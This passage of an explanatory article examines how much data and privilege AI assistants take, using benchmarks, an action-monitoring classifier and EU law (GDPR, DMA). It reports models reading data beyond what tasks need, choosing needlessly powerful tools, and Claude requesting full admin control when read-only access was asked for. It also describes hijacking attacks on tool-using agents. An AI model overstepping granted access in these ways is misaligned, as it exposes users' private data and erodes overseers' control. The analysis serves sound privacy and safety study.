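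The model learns what people would allow, which differs from what a task needs. For someone who shares too much, even perfect predictions would give the assistant too much access.

Anthropic's auto mode instead uses a second model to judge whether an action is dangerous. It blocked 89% of the commands that the 1,053 testers saw, including 800 that a tester had approved. It missed six that a tester had caught, and 110 got past both auto mode and the tester. Its performance did not decline during long sessions. When an Anthropic employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, Claude chose a role with full administrative control, and auto mode caught the mismatch.

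That is close to a least-privilege check, but auto mode mainly targets actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It might not stop an assistant from reading 500 photos to find one if the assistant has permission to read them.

### Whether models take only what they need

Much of this machinery would be unnecessary if models kept to the data a task requires. *PrivacyPeek* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,182 tasks with invented records and no attacker. The model could finish every task with a narrow request, such as one for two laboratory results instead of a patient's whole record. Four of the models scored as follows.

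| Model | Tasks completed | Cases in which it read data beyond the task |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54.5% | 6.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 85.7% | 20.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80.0% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.5% | 52.0% |

More capable models generally read more than they needed. But GPT-5.1 completed almost as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4 while overreaching less than half as often, so competence doesn't require excess reading. Instructing the models to be careful reduced the excess only slightly. The tasks used text records instead of photos, and newer models from Anthropic and OpenAI may behave differently.

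*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) describes *ToolPrivBench*, which tests for a similar habit in how models choose tools. Each of its 544 scenarios offers six tools that can all do the job, three ordinary and three needlessly powerful. To change an employee's manager, for example, a model can use the normal personnel form or write directly to the company's database. In the main test, each ordinary tool fails once with a temporary error and works on the second try. With photos, the equivalent would be a model that exports a whole album because the tool for fetching one picture timed out.

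In October 2026, Parkinson and colleagues ran the scenarios on eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They tested whether labeling each tool with its power, from 1 to 10, helps. The labels cut premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, but on most models they mainly delayed the use of those tools until the ordinary ones had failed. The labels worked better when combined with an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool. In the best result, the share of tasks that a model completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%, but the model still used a powerful tool or failed to finish in nearly half the scenarios.

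Attacks make broad access much riskier. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports attempts to hijack agents that had real tools for managing cloud services, databases and personal data. On average, the attacks succeeded 90.55% of the time against agents that chose their actions step by step and 79.05% of the time against agents that planned first. Withholding a broad tool is safer than asking the model not to use it.

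All these tests are narrower than real use. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in agents, finds that every benchmark it covers tests a single surface, such as a database or an agent's memory. A phone assistant may have the photo library, files, messages and screen open at once.

### Data minimisation in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits the defaults companies can choose. It requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose of the processing. This principle, called data minimisation, is close to least privilege, but it governs what an organisation does with data rather than what a program is able to do. Another article requires organisations to process only the necessary data by default, and applies this to how much they collect, how long they keep it and who can access it.

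For the expense task, a company would find it hard to argue that it needed to upload 12,000 photos when one was enough. It couldn't excuse the upload by saying the model chose to do it, because the GDPR has no exception for that. But the GDPR doesn't apply to purely personal or household activity, so it generally wouldn't cover someone who runs a model at home on their own photos.

How much data an assistant needs depends largely on how the company defines the purpose. The necessary data is easy to identify if the purpose is to enter one receipt, but almost anything might be relevant if the purpose is to provide a helpful personal assistant. The GDPR requires purposes to be specific and explicit, which makes the broader definition harder to defend, but it gives no method for calculating the minimum data for a particular request.

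One way to decide what a task needs is the data minimisation test in *PrivacyPeek*, which counts an item as necessary only if removing it would prevent the model from completing the task correctly. The researchers could work this out by hand for 1,182 prepared tasks, but an assistant's software would have to do so within seconds for new requests.

### Equal access for rival assistants

Another European law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), can instead lead to assistants getting more access. It sets competition rules for very large technology platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, and requires them to give other companies free access to the same operating system features that their own services use. In 2023, the European Commission, which enforces the law, named iOS, Android and Windows among the systems covered, but not macOS. If Google's Gemini can use an Android feature to act inside other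 apps, the maker of a rival assistant can ask for access to the same feature. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify what Google must do for competing AI services on Android.

Platform owners object that this would give many more companies deep access to people's devices. In December 2024, Apple said that Meta had made 15 requests for access to its technology, more than any other company, and that granting them all could let Meta read users' messages and email and scan their photos. A platform also can't check what a rival does with data on its own servers. A rival assistant may be easier to fool with a prompt injection, which would give the attacker whatever access the platform has given the assistant.

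Meta replied that Apple was using privacy as an excuse for not opening its systems. Supporters of the rules can also point out that Siri itself combines private data, strangers' text and the ability to act, so if Apple considers that combination too dangerous for a competitor, it has to explain why it is safe for Siri. The DMA lets gatekeepers take security measures that are strictly necessary and proportionate if they can justify them. Rivals must also comply with the GDPR, which limits data collection.

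Both sides have a point, but a platform could give all assistants equal access without giving them broad access. It could let every assistant, including its own, send a request to the same search component on the phone and receive only the photo that the user confirms. A rival could then compete at filling in the expense form without reading the user's photo library. Apple's objection is much weaker against this arrangement than against giving Meta the whole library.

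Under the narrow arrangement, the platform would also have to hold its own assistant to the limits it wants to impose on rivals. If that assistant kept direct access to everything, rivals could reasonably ask for the same. The DMA doesn't require the platform to choose the narrow arrangement, and a broad permission that applies to everyone may be quicker to build.
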